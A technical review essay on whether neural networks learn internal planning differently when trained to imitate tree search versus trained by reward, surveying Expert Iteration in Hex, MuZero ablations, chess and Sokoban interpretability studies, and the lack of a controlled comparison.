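# Search imitation or reward: the missing controlled comparison of how neural networks learn to plan

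## Two ways to train a network to look ahead, and the missing comparison

Programs that play board games have traditionally looked ahead by explicit search. The program tries out a move, then the possible replies, then the answers to those replies, and picks the move that leads to the best results. A neural network can also play without search, by taking in a position, doing a fixed amount of arithmetic and returning a move. Researchers have nevertheless found information inside such networks about moves several turns ahead, and in some cases have shown that this information affects the network's current move.

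Networks that look ahead have come from two kinds of training. In one, a search algorithm analyses many positions and the network learns to reproduce the results. In the other, the network plays games and learns from reward alone, as training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. It is an open question how much this choice affects what forms inside the network. The answer matters for language models, which can learn to reason from copied examples or from reward. It also bears on a worry in AI safety about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective.

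### One position and a hundred simulations

Suppose a game position has three legal moves, A, B and C. A policy network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible action, here 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The game gives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The return is the total reward from some point onwards, which in this game is just the final result. Many networks also output a value estimate, which forecasts the return from the current position. In this example, games continuing with A have an average return of 0.5, and games continuing with B or C have an average return of 0. The network gives B the highest probability, even though A is the better move.

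Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can reveal this before anyone plays a move. It runs simulations one at a time. Each starts from the current position and follows moves already examined until it reaches a new position. The algorithm adds that position to its tree, estimates how good it is, and uses the estimate to update the average result and visit count of every move along the path. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes an older form in which the estimate comes from playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, takes the estimate from its network's value output.

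What makes the search selective is the rule for choosing the next path. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give the version that AlphaZero-style systems use. At each step the simulation follows the move with the highest score

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the move's average result so far, $P(a)$ the policy network's probability for it, $N(a)$ its visit count, $N$ the total number of visits and $c$ a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favours and that the search has so far neglected.

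Suppose that after 30 simulations A has 8 visits and an average of 0.4, while B has 15 visits, C has 7, and both average 0. With $c = 2$ the scores are about 0.64 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.41 for C, so the next simulation goes to A. B got most of the early simulations because the network gave it the highest prior probability, but its score has since fallen below the other two. After 100 simulations, A, B and C might have 70, 20 and 10 visits, and a program running the search would play A.

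### The two updates on the same position

Those counts, divided by 100, give a search-distilled target for the policy network: 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the target and the network's output, which Anthony and colleagues write as

$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

with $n(s,a)/n(s)$ the share of visits that move $a$ received in position $s$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ the network's probability for it. For the numbers above the loss is 1.39. It can fall no lower than 0.80, the value it reaches when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares.

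Model-free reward training needs neither a search nor a model of the environment to compute its update. The network picks a move by sampling from its own probabilities, the game runs to its end, and the update is

$$(g - v)\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s),$$

the form that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) use in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Here $a$ is the move actually played, $g$ the return and $v$ the value estimate, which serves as a baseline. If the game went better than forecast, the move becomes more likely; if it went worse, less likely. This is the policy gradient.

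A policy network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities, so the two updates are easiest to compare by how hard each one pushes on each raw score. For the search-distilled target, the push is the visit share minus the current probability. For the policy gradient, we assume that the network plays B and that the value estimate is 0.1, the correct average return for this policy.

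| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Share of visits | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Push from the visit shares | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Push from reward, B played and won | −0.18 | +0.45 | −0.27 |
| Push from reward, B played and lost | +0.22 | −0.55 | +0.33 |
| Average push from reward over many games | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The visit shares give separate information about every move, while the game with B gives information only about B. The scores of A and C shift only because probabilities must sum to one, and they shift in proportion to the probabilities those moves already had. So after a loss with B, C's score rises more than A's, although A is the good move. If B happens to win, training makes B more likely even though it was a mistake.

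Over many games the errors cancel. The last row of the table correctly shows A going up and the other two going down, so the policy gradient here is noisy but correct on average. However, it needs the network to play A, which happens in only one game out of five. Miłosz and colleagues describe the extreme case, where a move's probability reaches zero and training cannot bring it back because it never observes the move's reward again.

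They also have data that fit this explanation. They took a chess network that had learned from search results and trained it further on rewards from its own games. Among the puzzle positions that the original network got wrong, the further training fixed about 41% of those where the winning move had started with a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 where it had started below 0.05. The run lasted only about two thousand steps, and the versions they analysed were trained with a penalty for diverging from the original network, so a lack of sampling may not be the whole explanation.

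The extra information in the visit shares takes more compute to produce. A hundred simulations take roughly a hundred network queries (forward passes), while ordinary play takes about one per move. At an equal budget, search imitation therefore trains on far fewer moves than reward learning, but gets more information from each. A search-distilled target can also be wrong, because it depends on value estimates that may be poor.

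### Reward on both sides

AlphaZero-style training uses reward as well as search, so the labels "search" and "reward" don't cleanly separate the two routes. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, follows the AlphaZero pattern. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that its policy output learns to match the visit counts of a search, while its value output learns to predict the final result of the game. Game results therefore affect the policy indirectly, because they train the value estimates that guide the search, and the search produces the policy targets.

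The two routes differ in how training assigns credit to individual moves. In search distillation, the search assigns credit at each position by comparing continuations, many of which never occur in a real game. Model-free reward training makes no such comparison and instead assigns credit through statistics over many games.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) describes tree search as a way to estimate the value of each available action, and replaces it with a network that learns those values directly from returns. This method produces a policy target covering every move without any search. If a search-distilled network planned better than one trained by policy gradient, the reason might therefore be the fuller target, with search only a compute-heavy way to produce it.

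Neither training method is obviously more likely to produce planning. Visit shares come from a search that looks ahead, which is a reason to expect a network trained on them to learn to look ahead too. But the network is given only the totals. Figures like "70, 20, 10" don't record which replies the search examined or why B failed, and a network might match them by recognising patterns on the board. Reward contains even less information about how to choose a move. Still, in a game where one careless move is enough to lose, a network that could work out consequences would collect more reward than one that couldn't, so training on reward might also produce planning.

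### Look-ahead, planning and good habits

Suppose move A is strong because it forces a reply that allows a second move to win. Three networks might all learn to give A a probability of 0.7, for different reasons.

One network uses heuristics, rules of thumb that connect features of the current board to good moves. It has learned that moves like A tend to work when the opposing king is exposed, and it does not represent the second move. Another network has look-ahead. It represents the winning second move, and that representation causally affects its current choice, so removing it would make A less likely. The last network does internal planning. It forms the line beginning with A and perhaps another beginning with B, predicts where each leads, and chooses a move by comparing them.

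This stronger notion follows Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They require an agent to form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, to evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and to let them influence what it does. The agent does not need an explicit model of the environment, as long as it predicts consequences somehow. They apply the definition to a network trained on reward alone that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and conclude that it plans. They remark that the earlier chess work by Erik Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead but did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

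Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour rather than by what happens inside the network. They asked whether an agent copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra thinking time. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that learns to emulate a planning process almost perfectly, which is a central question for search-distilled networks. On their approach, it probably shouldn't. On the definition of Bush and colleagues, the answer depends on how the network does the emulation. Strong play alone can't show this, because a large enough stock of heuristics could produce the same moves.

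Researchers therefore use two tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept, such as "a box will leave this square to the left", from a network's activations. An intervention changes the activations to test whether they cause the behaviour. Probes alone are weak evidence of planning, because a successful probe may have found either a plan or only a summary of the board from which the future is easy to guess. Even a forecast can be an incomplete plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that the direction of every future box push does not determine the order of the pushes or the route the player takes between them.

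### What nobody has compared

Researchers have compared search imitation with reward training while keeping the network, game and budget nearly fixed. Anthony and colleagues trained identical networks to play the board game Hex, using imitation of tree search and policy gradient, and Ota and colleagues compared the two routes on five board games. These comparisons measured playing strength. The studies that tested for look-ahead or planning inside a network each examined only one route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) followed Bush and colleagues in analyzing the internals of a Sokoban network trained by reward. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) both studied Leela's networks, which were trained to imitate search. Comparing the Sokoban and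 chess findings doesn't do much to isolate the effect of training, because the game and architecture also differ.

The missing study would train two copies of the same network on the same game with the same budget, one on search-distilled targets and the other by model-free reward training. It would then apply the same tests for internal planning to both, with no search at evaluation. As of early December 2026, no such study appears to exist. Bush and colleagues left to future work the question of how training factors affect the emergence of planning, but they named architecture and environment as examples, not the training signal.

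Switching off search at evaluation matters because search can hide how well a network plays unaided. *PokaiTrainer*, a 2026 project on competitive Pokémon battles, compared a policy trained on a quarter of a million games using PPO, a common policy-gradient method, with a network trained on one round of searched games. The PPO policy won 58 to 42 when the network played directly from its policy output, without search, but the network won 73% of games when it searched during play. The two policies also differed in architecture, so this is not a clean test of the training methods.

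Some studies come close to this comparison. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four agents on Sokoban for 25 million transitions each and measured how well the agents' inner states predicted their next five actions. One agent was MuZero, which runs MCTS inside a learned model of the game. Another was a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network trained on reward, of the type Bush and colleagues later examined. Access to MuZero's plan raised prediction accuracy from 40% to 87%, while the DRC's activations gave only a moderate gain. But MuZero's "inner state" was the most visited line of its explicit search, and the researchers did not test what its network had learned. The agents also had different architectures, and the researchers treated interpretability as outside the paper's scope.

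In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied what search during training leaves in a network's weights. They trained AlphaZero-style networks for Gomoku and Go with and without a module that steered the search towards urgent tactical moves, then removed the module for evaluation. In Gomoku, networks trained with the stronger form of guidance still found the necessary defence in 26.3% of positions, against 13.8% for networks trained without it. The advantage nearly vanished on unfamiliar patterns, which suggests that the networks had learned heuristics more than planning. However, every network had learned from search and still ran a 32-simulation search when tested.

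The closest work from late 2026 is the chess study by Miłosz and colleagues. Reward training after search distillation raised accuracy on puzzles with a forced mate in four from 77% to about 81%, but barely changed overall playing strength. The gain could come from better look-ahead, or only from reordering moves the network already ranked near the top. Their analysis of the positions that reward training corrected suggests reordering. They ran no probes or interventions, and they had no reward-only network for comparison because their network learned from search first.

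The work of examining a second network may now be less of an obstacle. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not the answers. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings. They did better with probes than with causal interventions, which are harder and which a claim of planning depends on.

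## Hex: imitating tree search against policy gradient

In 2017, Anthony and colleagues ran an early experiment close to the missing comparison. They compared imitation of tree search with policy gradient in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells, 9×9 in this experiment. One player tries to build an unbroken chain from the top edge to the bottom, and the other from left to right. Stones never move, and no game ends in a draw.

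### The Expert Iteration loop

Imitation normally needs an expert that is better than the learner, and it stops helping once the learner has caught up. Anthony and colleagues got around this by using the learner to improve the expert, a method they called Expert Iteration. The expert is an MCTS search and the learner, or apprentice, is the policy network. Each round has four steps:

1. The network plays games against itself without search, and the program collects positions from them.
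2. The search runs from each of these positions and produces a training target.
3. The network trains to reproduce the targets.
4. The program builds a new search that uses the retrained network as its guide.

The guidance in step 4 is an extra term in the score that decides which move a simulation follows. In a 2017 blog post on the method, *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, the team gave the score as

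$$\text{UCT}(s,a) + w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}.$$

UCT is an older search rule that adds a bonus for rarely visited moves to each move's average result. The network adds another term, $w\hat\pi(a\mid s)/(n(s,a)+1)$, where $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ is its probability for the move, $n(s,a)$ is the move's visit count, and $w$ is a constant. If $w$ is 10, an untried move with a probability of 0.3 starts with a term of 3, and one with a probability of 0.01 starts with 0.1. The first move needs 29 visits before its term drops to 0.1. The network therefore has the most influence early in the search, and simulation results dominate later.

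The first expert was plain MCTS, with no network to guide it. It ran 10,000 simulations per position and evaluated new positions by random playouts to the end of the game. After a network learned to imitate this search, a search guided by that network won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. A reviewer of the paper by Anthony and colleagues objected that the match would be fairer with equal thinking time than with equal numbers of simulations. The objection has some force because the network roughly halved the speed of the search, but that slowdown seems unlikely to explain so large a margin.

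### Copying the chosen move or the visit shares

Step 2 does not specify what the network should copy. One option is the chosen-move target, which gives probability 1 to the move the search visited most and 0 to all others. The other is each move's share of the visits.

Chosen-move and visit-share targets differ most when the search finds two moves about equally good. Suppose moves A, B and C received 51%, 48% and 1% of the visits, and the network currently gives them probabilities of 0.48, 0.51 and 0.01. The chosen-move target pushes A's raw score up by 0.52 and B's down by 0.51. The visit-share target pushes A's up and B's down by only 0.03. Training on visit shares therefore does little to separate near-equal moves and leaves more of the network's capacity for positions where the choice matters.

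Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the expert's chosen move and another to predict its visit shares, with the same plain MCTS as the expert for both. The two networks predicted the expert's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the chosen-move network and 47.7% for the visit-share network. But the visit-share network played better, by 50±13 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other network. The same reviewer had asked whether the networks sampled their moves in these matches, since the two targets might produce more or less spread-out probabilities. In the final version both networks always played their most probable move, so sampling can't explain the difference.

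The same search produced both targets, so the amount of information in a target affected playing strength even when the source was fixed. Comparing visit shares with reward changes both the source and the amount of information, so that comparison alone can't separate their effects.

The reverse experiment also exists, with the search held fixed and the form of the update changed. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, were unhappy with visit shares because MCTS visits some weak moves just to check them, and a policy trained on the counts copies this exploration. They used the search's value estimates instead, in the update

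$$\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the search's estimate of the return after move $a$. This is a policy gradient in which search results replace game results. In the three-move example from the previous section, a search with correct estimates would push the scores of A, B and C by +0.08, −0.05 and −0.03 in a single update. Reward training reached those numbers only as an average over many games.

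Across several board games, the resulting policies were at least as strong as policies trained on visit shares, and significantly stronger in some. They were linear functions of board features, so it's unclear how far the result extends to deep networks.

Soemers and colleagues' update had an estimate for every move but still failed to revive neglected ones, so a lack of sampling can't explain the problem. In Yavalath, where four in a row wins but three in a row loses, the policy first learned to avoid lines of three. Moves that completed a line of four looked similar and ended up with probabilities near zero. Because the update is proportional to a move's current probability, it hardly raised them even when the search rated them highly. Training on visit shares doesn't scale the update by that probability. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from the update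 formula, regardless of where the information comes from.

### The contest with REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the basic form of policy gradient, applied here to games the network plays against itself. DeepMind used essentially this method to train the policy network of AlphaGo, its first champion Go program, after first training it to imitate human players. Anthony and colleagues also used imitation followed by REINFORCE, but their network imitated MCTS instead of human players.

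Expert Iteration and policy gradient used identical policy networks and no value networks, so neither method had an extra component. The paper plots average Elo over five runs of each method, with 90% confidence intervals, against the number of network evaluations. Expert Iteration learned stronger policies faster. Training had not fully converged, so the experiment is better evidence about how fast each method learns than about the level it would eventually reach.

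*Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning* gives two reasons for the result. The first is that imitation is generally easier than reinforcement learning. The second is that imitating a search in effect teaches the apprentice to play against many opponents. In self-play, a move that beats the current network earns reward, but it may win only because that network tends to answer it badly. A search recommends a move only after trying many replies and finding no good one.

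The second reason is plausible, but it concerns the quality of the training signal more than what the network does with it. The experiment also didn't distinguish between these two reasons, or rule out the simpler possibility that visit shares carry more information per position.

### How well matched the two sides were

The shared starting point is the biggest obstacle to using this experiment to test how planning arises. Both methods began with the network that had already learned to imitate plain MCTS. This is a sensible control for comparing playing strength, since neither method gets a head start, but it means no network was trained on reward alone. Any look-ahead found in the REINFORCE network might have come from the initial imitation, and we would learn little about either method from finding it in both final networks. Examining the starting network would show which features were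 already there, but not what training on reward could have produced from random weights. The later chess study by Miłosz and colleagues has the same limitation.

Leaving out value networks gave the search some advantage, because it left REINFORCE without a learned baseline. If a value network predicted 0.8 for a position, a win would produce an update of size 0.2 with the baseline and 1 without it, so the updates were probably noisier. The search had no value network either, but it could still evaluate positions with random playouts.

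The measure of compute counts only network evaluations, so it leaves out those playouts, which need just the rules of the game and some processor time. Consulting the network had made the search about twice as slow, so about half of the guided search's running time probably went to playouts and other uncounted work. REINFORCE does little computation outside the network, so the omission favours Expert Iteration. A reviewer of Anthony and colleagues' paper asked what "NN evaluations" meant and pointed out that the search needs a model of the environment.

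Expert Iteration also sees many more games than REINFORCE. The first expert used 10,000 simulations per position, so the program sees 10,000 games played to the end, though with random moves, before it produces a single training target. REINFORCE gets one result per game. Expert Iteration's lead might not be as large if the comparison counted all the compute used. The ranking also doesn't hold for every reward method in Hex. Ota and colleagues found in 2026 that their search-free method learned the game more efficiently than several versions of AlphaZero.

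### What later researchers found inside a Hex network

Anthony and colleagues did not examine their networks for look-ahead. In the closest later work, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied a different 9×9 Hex network trained in the AlphaZero style. It looked for nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the bridge, where either of two empty cells between two stones would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other.

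Lovering and colleagues trained probes to detect each pattern in the network's activations. As a control, they trained probes on boards with the cells scrambled in a consistent way, which keeps the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. To test whether the system used a pattern, they built positions that a player would lose without completing it. The probes beat the control on most patterns, and by the end of training the system used all the helpful ones to win games. The search started passing these tests earlier in training than the network did on its own. This fits the idea that the search finds a pattern first and the network then learns it through imitation.

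However, a network could learn to complete bridges without looking ahead. A player completes a bridge in response to a stone already on the board, so the network could learn the right reply as a heuristic. Lovering and colleagues did not probe for future moves, and they left causal tests to later work. They also had no reward-trained network to compare, so their study doesn't supply the missing half of the 2017 experiment.

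### An expert without a tree

The expert in Expert Iteration doesn't have to be a tree search. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, replaced the tree with a copy of the policy network that keeps learning during the game. Before each move, the program simulates several hundred continuations. It chooses the first move of each with an AlphaZero-style formula and samples the rest from the copy. A value network judges the final position, and the copy receives a REINFORCE update,

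$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,V(s_L)\sum_{i=1}^{t}\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $V(s_L)$ is the value estimate at the end of the simulation and the sum runs over the moves sampled from the copy. Lines that ended well become more likely in the next simulation. MCTS stores what it has learned in a tree of visited positions, while this method stores it in the weights of the copy. To keep the cost down, the program updates only the layers that produce the policy output.

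The 2019 team compared this with MCTS and with a simpler search that samples from the network without adapting it. Each search used 800 simulations per move and was tested with networks from three stages of training. The table shows how many Elo points each search added over the same network playing without search.

| Stage of training | Fixed simulations | Policy Gradient Search | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
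| Early | 335 | 466 | 481 |
| Halfway | 153 | 198 | 244 |
| End | 125 | 166 | 171 |

Search helped less as the networks improved, perhaps because they had already learned some of what search used to add. Another possible reason is that the matches began from every legal opening move. Many of those openings give one side a large advantage, so two strong players may split those games however much one of them searches.

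The team then trained a network from scratch with each of the three searches as the expert. Tested without search, the network that imitated MCTS was the strongest, followed by those that imitated Policy Gradient Search and fixed simulations. The learning rate inside Policy Gradient Search was badly chosen for these networks, so it might have come closer to MCTS with better tuning. With search switched on, the system trained with Policy Gradient Search beat MoHex 2.0, the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273.

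These runs avoid the shared warm start, but all three networks learned from search, so the runs can't replace the missing comparison either. They do show that the 2017 result is weak evidence against policy gradients in general. The learning rule that lost to Expert Iteration in 2017 was good enough two years later to serve as the expert. By then it had a value network and only had to adapt to the game in progress, while in 2017 it had to learn a policy for every position from the results of whole games.

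The treeless expert would also be useful for studying planning. If a network learned from it and turned out to look ahead, the network could not have copied a search tree, because the expert never built one.

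## MuZero with its search removed piece by piece

The Hex experiment compared two complete training methods, so it couldn't show which use of search made the difference. Search can compute the training targets, choose the moves in training games (which determines the positions the network learns from), and choose the moves during testing. Expert Iteration collected its positions by letting the network play without search, so in training it used search only for targets. AlphaZero-style systems use search for all three. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) separated these uses by removing them from MuZero one at a time.

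### Planning in a learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out what position follows each move in its search. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

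The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent boards or screen images, into a hidden state $s^0$, an array of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ returns a policy and a value estimate for any hidden state.

To examine move A followed by reply D, MuZero computes $s^0$ from the real board, applies $g$ with A to get $s^1$, and applies $g$ again with D to get $s^2$. The value output for $s^2$ estimates how good that line is. MCTS runs on these hidden states much as it runs on real positions in AlphaZero. A hidden state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies, so it doesn't need to contain a picture of the board.

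MuZero trains on stretches of recorded games. It applies $g$ along the moves that were played, usually for five steps. At each step it adjusts the policy output towards the visit shares that a search produced at that position, the value output towards the return, and the reward output towards the observed reward.

When MuZero plays without search, it picks its move from $f(h(o_1,\dots,o_t))$ without running $g$. But the five-step predictions also train $h$. If a probe found future moves in $h$, they might be there because the network had learned to predict several steps ahead rather than because it had imitated a search. A standard AlphaZero network isn't trained to make multi-step predictions, so it would be a cleaner subject for the missing comparison.

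### Five versions of one agent

Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three simulated control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They scaled scores so that an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

| Version | Search for targets | Moves in training | Moves at evaluation | Median score |
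|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step deep | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full depth | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | One step deep | Full search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full depth | Full search | Policy network | 90.3% |
| Learn+Data+Eval (full MuZero) | Full depth | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Training on targets from deeper search added about 20 points to One-Step's score, as did using search to choose moves during training. Together they added about 44. Most of MuZero's advantage over One-Step therefore remained when the network played without search.

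One-Step is the closest of the five to model-free reward training, but it still learns a model and uses it to compare actions one step ahead. A policy gradient, by contrast, gets direct feedback only on the action taken, so the gap between One-Step and Learn is a poor estimate of the gap between reward training and search imitation.

One-Step's model also learned to predict only one step ahead, while the other versions' models learned to predict five, and this may matter a good deal. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent whose policy update looked just one step ahead, and the agent's Atari scores still fell when its model was trained on one step instead of five. Some of the gain from One-Step to Learn or Data may therefore come from the extra prediction training. Comparisons among Learn, Data and Learn+Data are cleaner because all three used five steps.

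Hamrick and colleagues gave every version the same number of learning steps, but not the same compute. Sokoban has five actions, so a one-step search has at most five next states to evaluate, while the full search ran 25 simulations. With equal compute, One-Step could have trained longer. They also tuned the settings for full MuZero and reused them for the reduced versions, which might have done better with their own tuning.

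### Better targets or better positions

The medians hide large differences between tasks. Full MuZero scores 100 in every row below.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn minus Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | +69.4 | 88.1 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | +14.3 | 55.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | +13.1 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | −8.9 | 87.7 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | −11.7 | 92.5 |
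| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | −17.5 | 100.3 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | −27.8 | 32.6 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | −37.3 | 96.8 |

Deep targets helped more in Sokoban, Go and Cheetah, while using search to choose the training moves helped more in the other five environments. The Data variant beat full MuZero in Hero and Minipacman, so deep targets seem to have hurt performance somewhat in those two.

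Sokoban is the most extreme case. Full MuZero solved 97% of puzzles and Learn+Data solved 85%. Learn's score corresponds to about 67%, and Data solved essentially none. Search-chosen moves were useless without deeper targets, but added about 18 percentage points with them. One-step targets failed in this agent with these settings, but we shouldn't conclude that Sokoban requires search targets, because the network that Bush and colleagues studied learned the game from reward alone.

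In Go, the opponent was Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. Learn won about 35% of games, Data about 25% and Learn+Data 40%. Adding deep targets to Data raised its win rate by 15 points, while adding search-chosen moves to Learn raised its win rate by only 5.

Acrobot is a double pendulum that the agent must swing up and balance, with reward only near the goal. Learn made no progress on this task at first, but it did obtain reward after Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct its observations. The initial failure was therefore partly due to a poor model, and it doesn't show that the agent needs search to find any reward.

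Training on positions from games played with search could hurt a network that later plays without it, because, as Miłosz and colleagues point out, the network will reach different positions on its own. But Learn+Data beat Learn on all eight tasks when both were evaluated without search, so the benefit of the better positions outweighed any harm from the mismatch.

This complicates the missing comparison between search imitation and reward, because if only the network trained on search results learned to plan, the cause might be its targets or the positions it trained on. Looking ahead helps a network more if it trains on more positions where a long combination wins, whatever its targets are. Training both networks on the same positions would remove this difference, though policy-gradient training normally uses games played by the network's own policy.

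### What a score with search measures

Full MuZero won 72% of its Go games against Pachi, but the version that played without search won 40%. Suppose a reward-trained network won 50% without search. Comparing it with full MuZero would wrongly rank it as the weaker network, because MuZero's network won fewer games when it also played without search.

In the original MuZero paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from rewards, and kept network size and the amount of training the same. On Ms. Pacman, the Q-learning version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score, but it played without search at evaluation while MuZero played with it. Search at evaluation probably explains only part of the gap, since Learn+Data, which searches only during training, reached 92.5% of full MuZero's score on that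 game in the later study. Still, the experiment doesn't measure how much the two networks differ when neither uses search at evaluation.

Subtracting the benefit of search from the final score doesn't solve the problem, as further results from Li and colleagues show. Their Gomoku network trained without the tactical module made 13.8% of necessary defences with the module off at evaluation and 100% with it on, a gain of 86.2 points. A network trained with the module also scored 100% with it on, but 26.3% with it off, so it had learned something from that training. Subtracting the 86.2 points from its score of 100% gives only 13.8%, which would wrongly suggest it had learned nothing. The subtraction fails because the module adds less to the better network, which misses fewer defences without it.

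Giving both networks the same search at evaluation wouldn't solve the problem either. Ota and colleagues found that a network trained without search also gets stronger with search at test time, so the result would still depend on both what each network learned and how well it works with search.

### Why search helped so much in Go and Acrobot

The median score in Acrobot was 620 with search and 203 without. The differences were much smaller outside Go and Acrobot, and there was none in Hero. In a separate test on the seven tasks other than Go, using search at evaluation added only 7.4 percentage points overall.

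*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) mentions one possible explanation for the small gains. The policy network may already be close to optimal by the end of training, which would leave search little to correct. This fits the Atari results of Schrittwieser and colleagues, who found that the network played well alone and that extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. They suggested that the policy had internalised the benefits of search. But a network could do this by learning better habits, so the result doesn't show that it had learned to search internally.

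In Go, by contrast, longer searches gave large gains throughout training. The exact arrangement of stones can change the best move, and a network with a fixed amount of computation may not be able to work out every case. Acrobot may be similar in that swinging up and balancing the pendulum takes precise control, and search can correct small errors at every step. Hamrick and colleagues found that increasing the number of simulations further tended to help there.

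In their own experiments, He and colleagues found evidence of a different limit, the learned model. In two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, the model made larger errors on action sequences that MuZero rarely chose. When they removed the policy's guidance from the search, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three environments. The guidance keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is reliable, but it also makes it harder to find a good move that the network has overlooked.

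Model errors probably don't explain most of the small gains in Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. When they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, larger searches improved on the standard agent by a median of only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator had information the agent couldn't see.

The performance gaps between agents with and without search may also overstate what the network lacks. The agents sampled moves from the policy instead of always taking the most probable one, and in Sokoban a single bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Always playing the most probable move might have narrowed these gaps.

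### When search makes play worse

Search at evaluation can also make a network look worse than it is. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search that ignored the policy network and tried every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed even with the real simulator, and in Sokoban the agent did substantially worse with this search than with the policy network alone. Because the simulator was perfect, the most likely cause is the value function, which had been trained on few of the positions that follow unlikely moves.

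*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in simulated robot control by adding a three-step search to MR.Q, an algorithm that learns a model but normally acts without search. MR.Q's average score on one group of standard tasks fell from 1.46 to 0.67. Search helped a similar algorithm, TD-MPC2, on most tasks. The two algorithms' models were about equally accurate, so model accuracy couldn't explain the difference.

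The researchers traced the harm to overestimated values. Suppose three actions are all worth 0, but the value function estimates them at 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. A search that picks the highest estimate will choose the first and overestimate its value by 0.3. The more unfamiliar actions the search considers, the more likely it is to find one whose value is badly overestimated. Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest of their estimates, so an action got a high value only if all ten estimates were high. With this and some smaller changes, the searching agent scored 1.54 on the same tasks.

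These results come from continuous control, and the search also chose the actions during training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of search at evaluation. Search also improved MR.Q's score on one group of humanoid tasks even without the fix. But the results show that search can raise or lower the score depending on the value estimates, so a score with search can't be treated as an upper limit on what the network can do alone.

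### How deep the targets need to be

Hamrick and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the network searched during training, keeping the number of simulations fixed and testing without search. Depth made little difference on most tasks, and searching only two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search still helped in both, with a rank correlation between depth and score of 0.96 in Go and 0.59 in Sokoban. In Minipacman the correlation was −0.88, so deeper search made the network worse.

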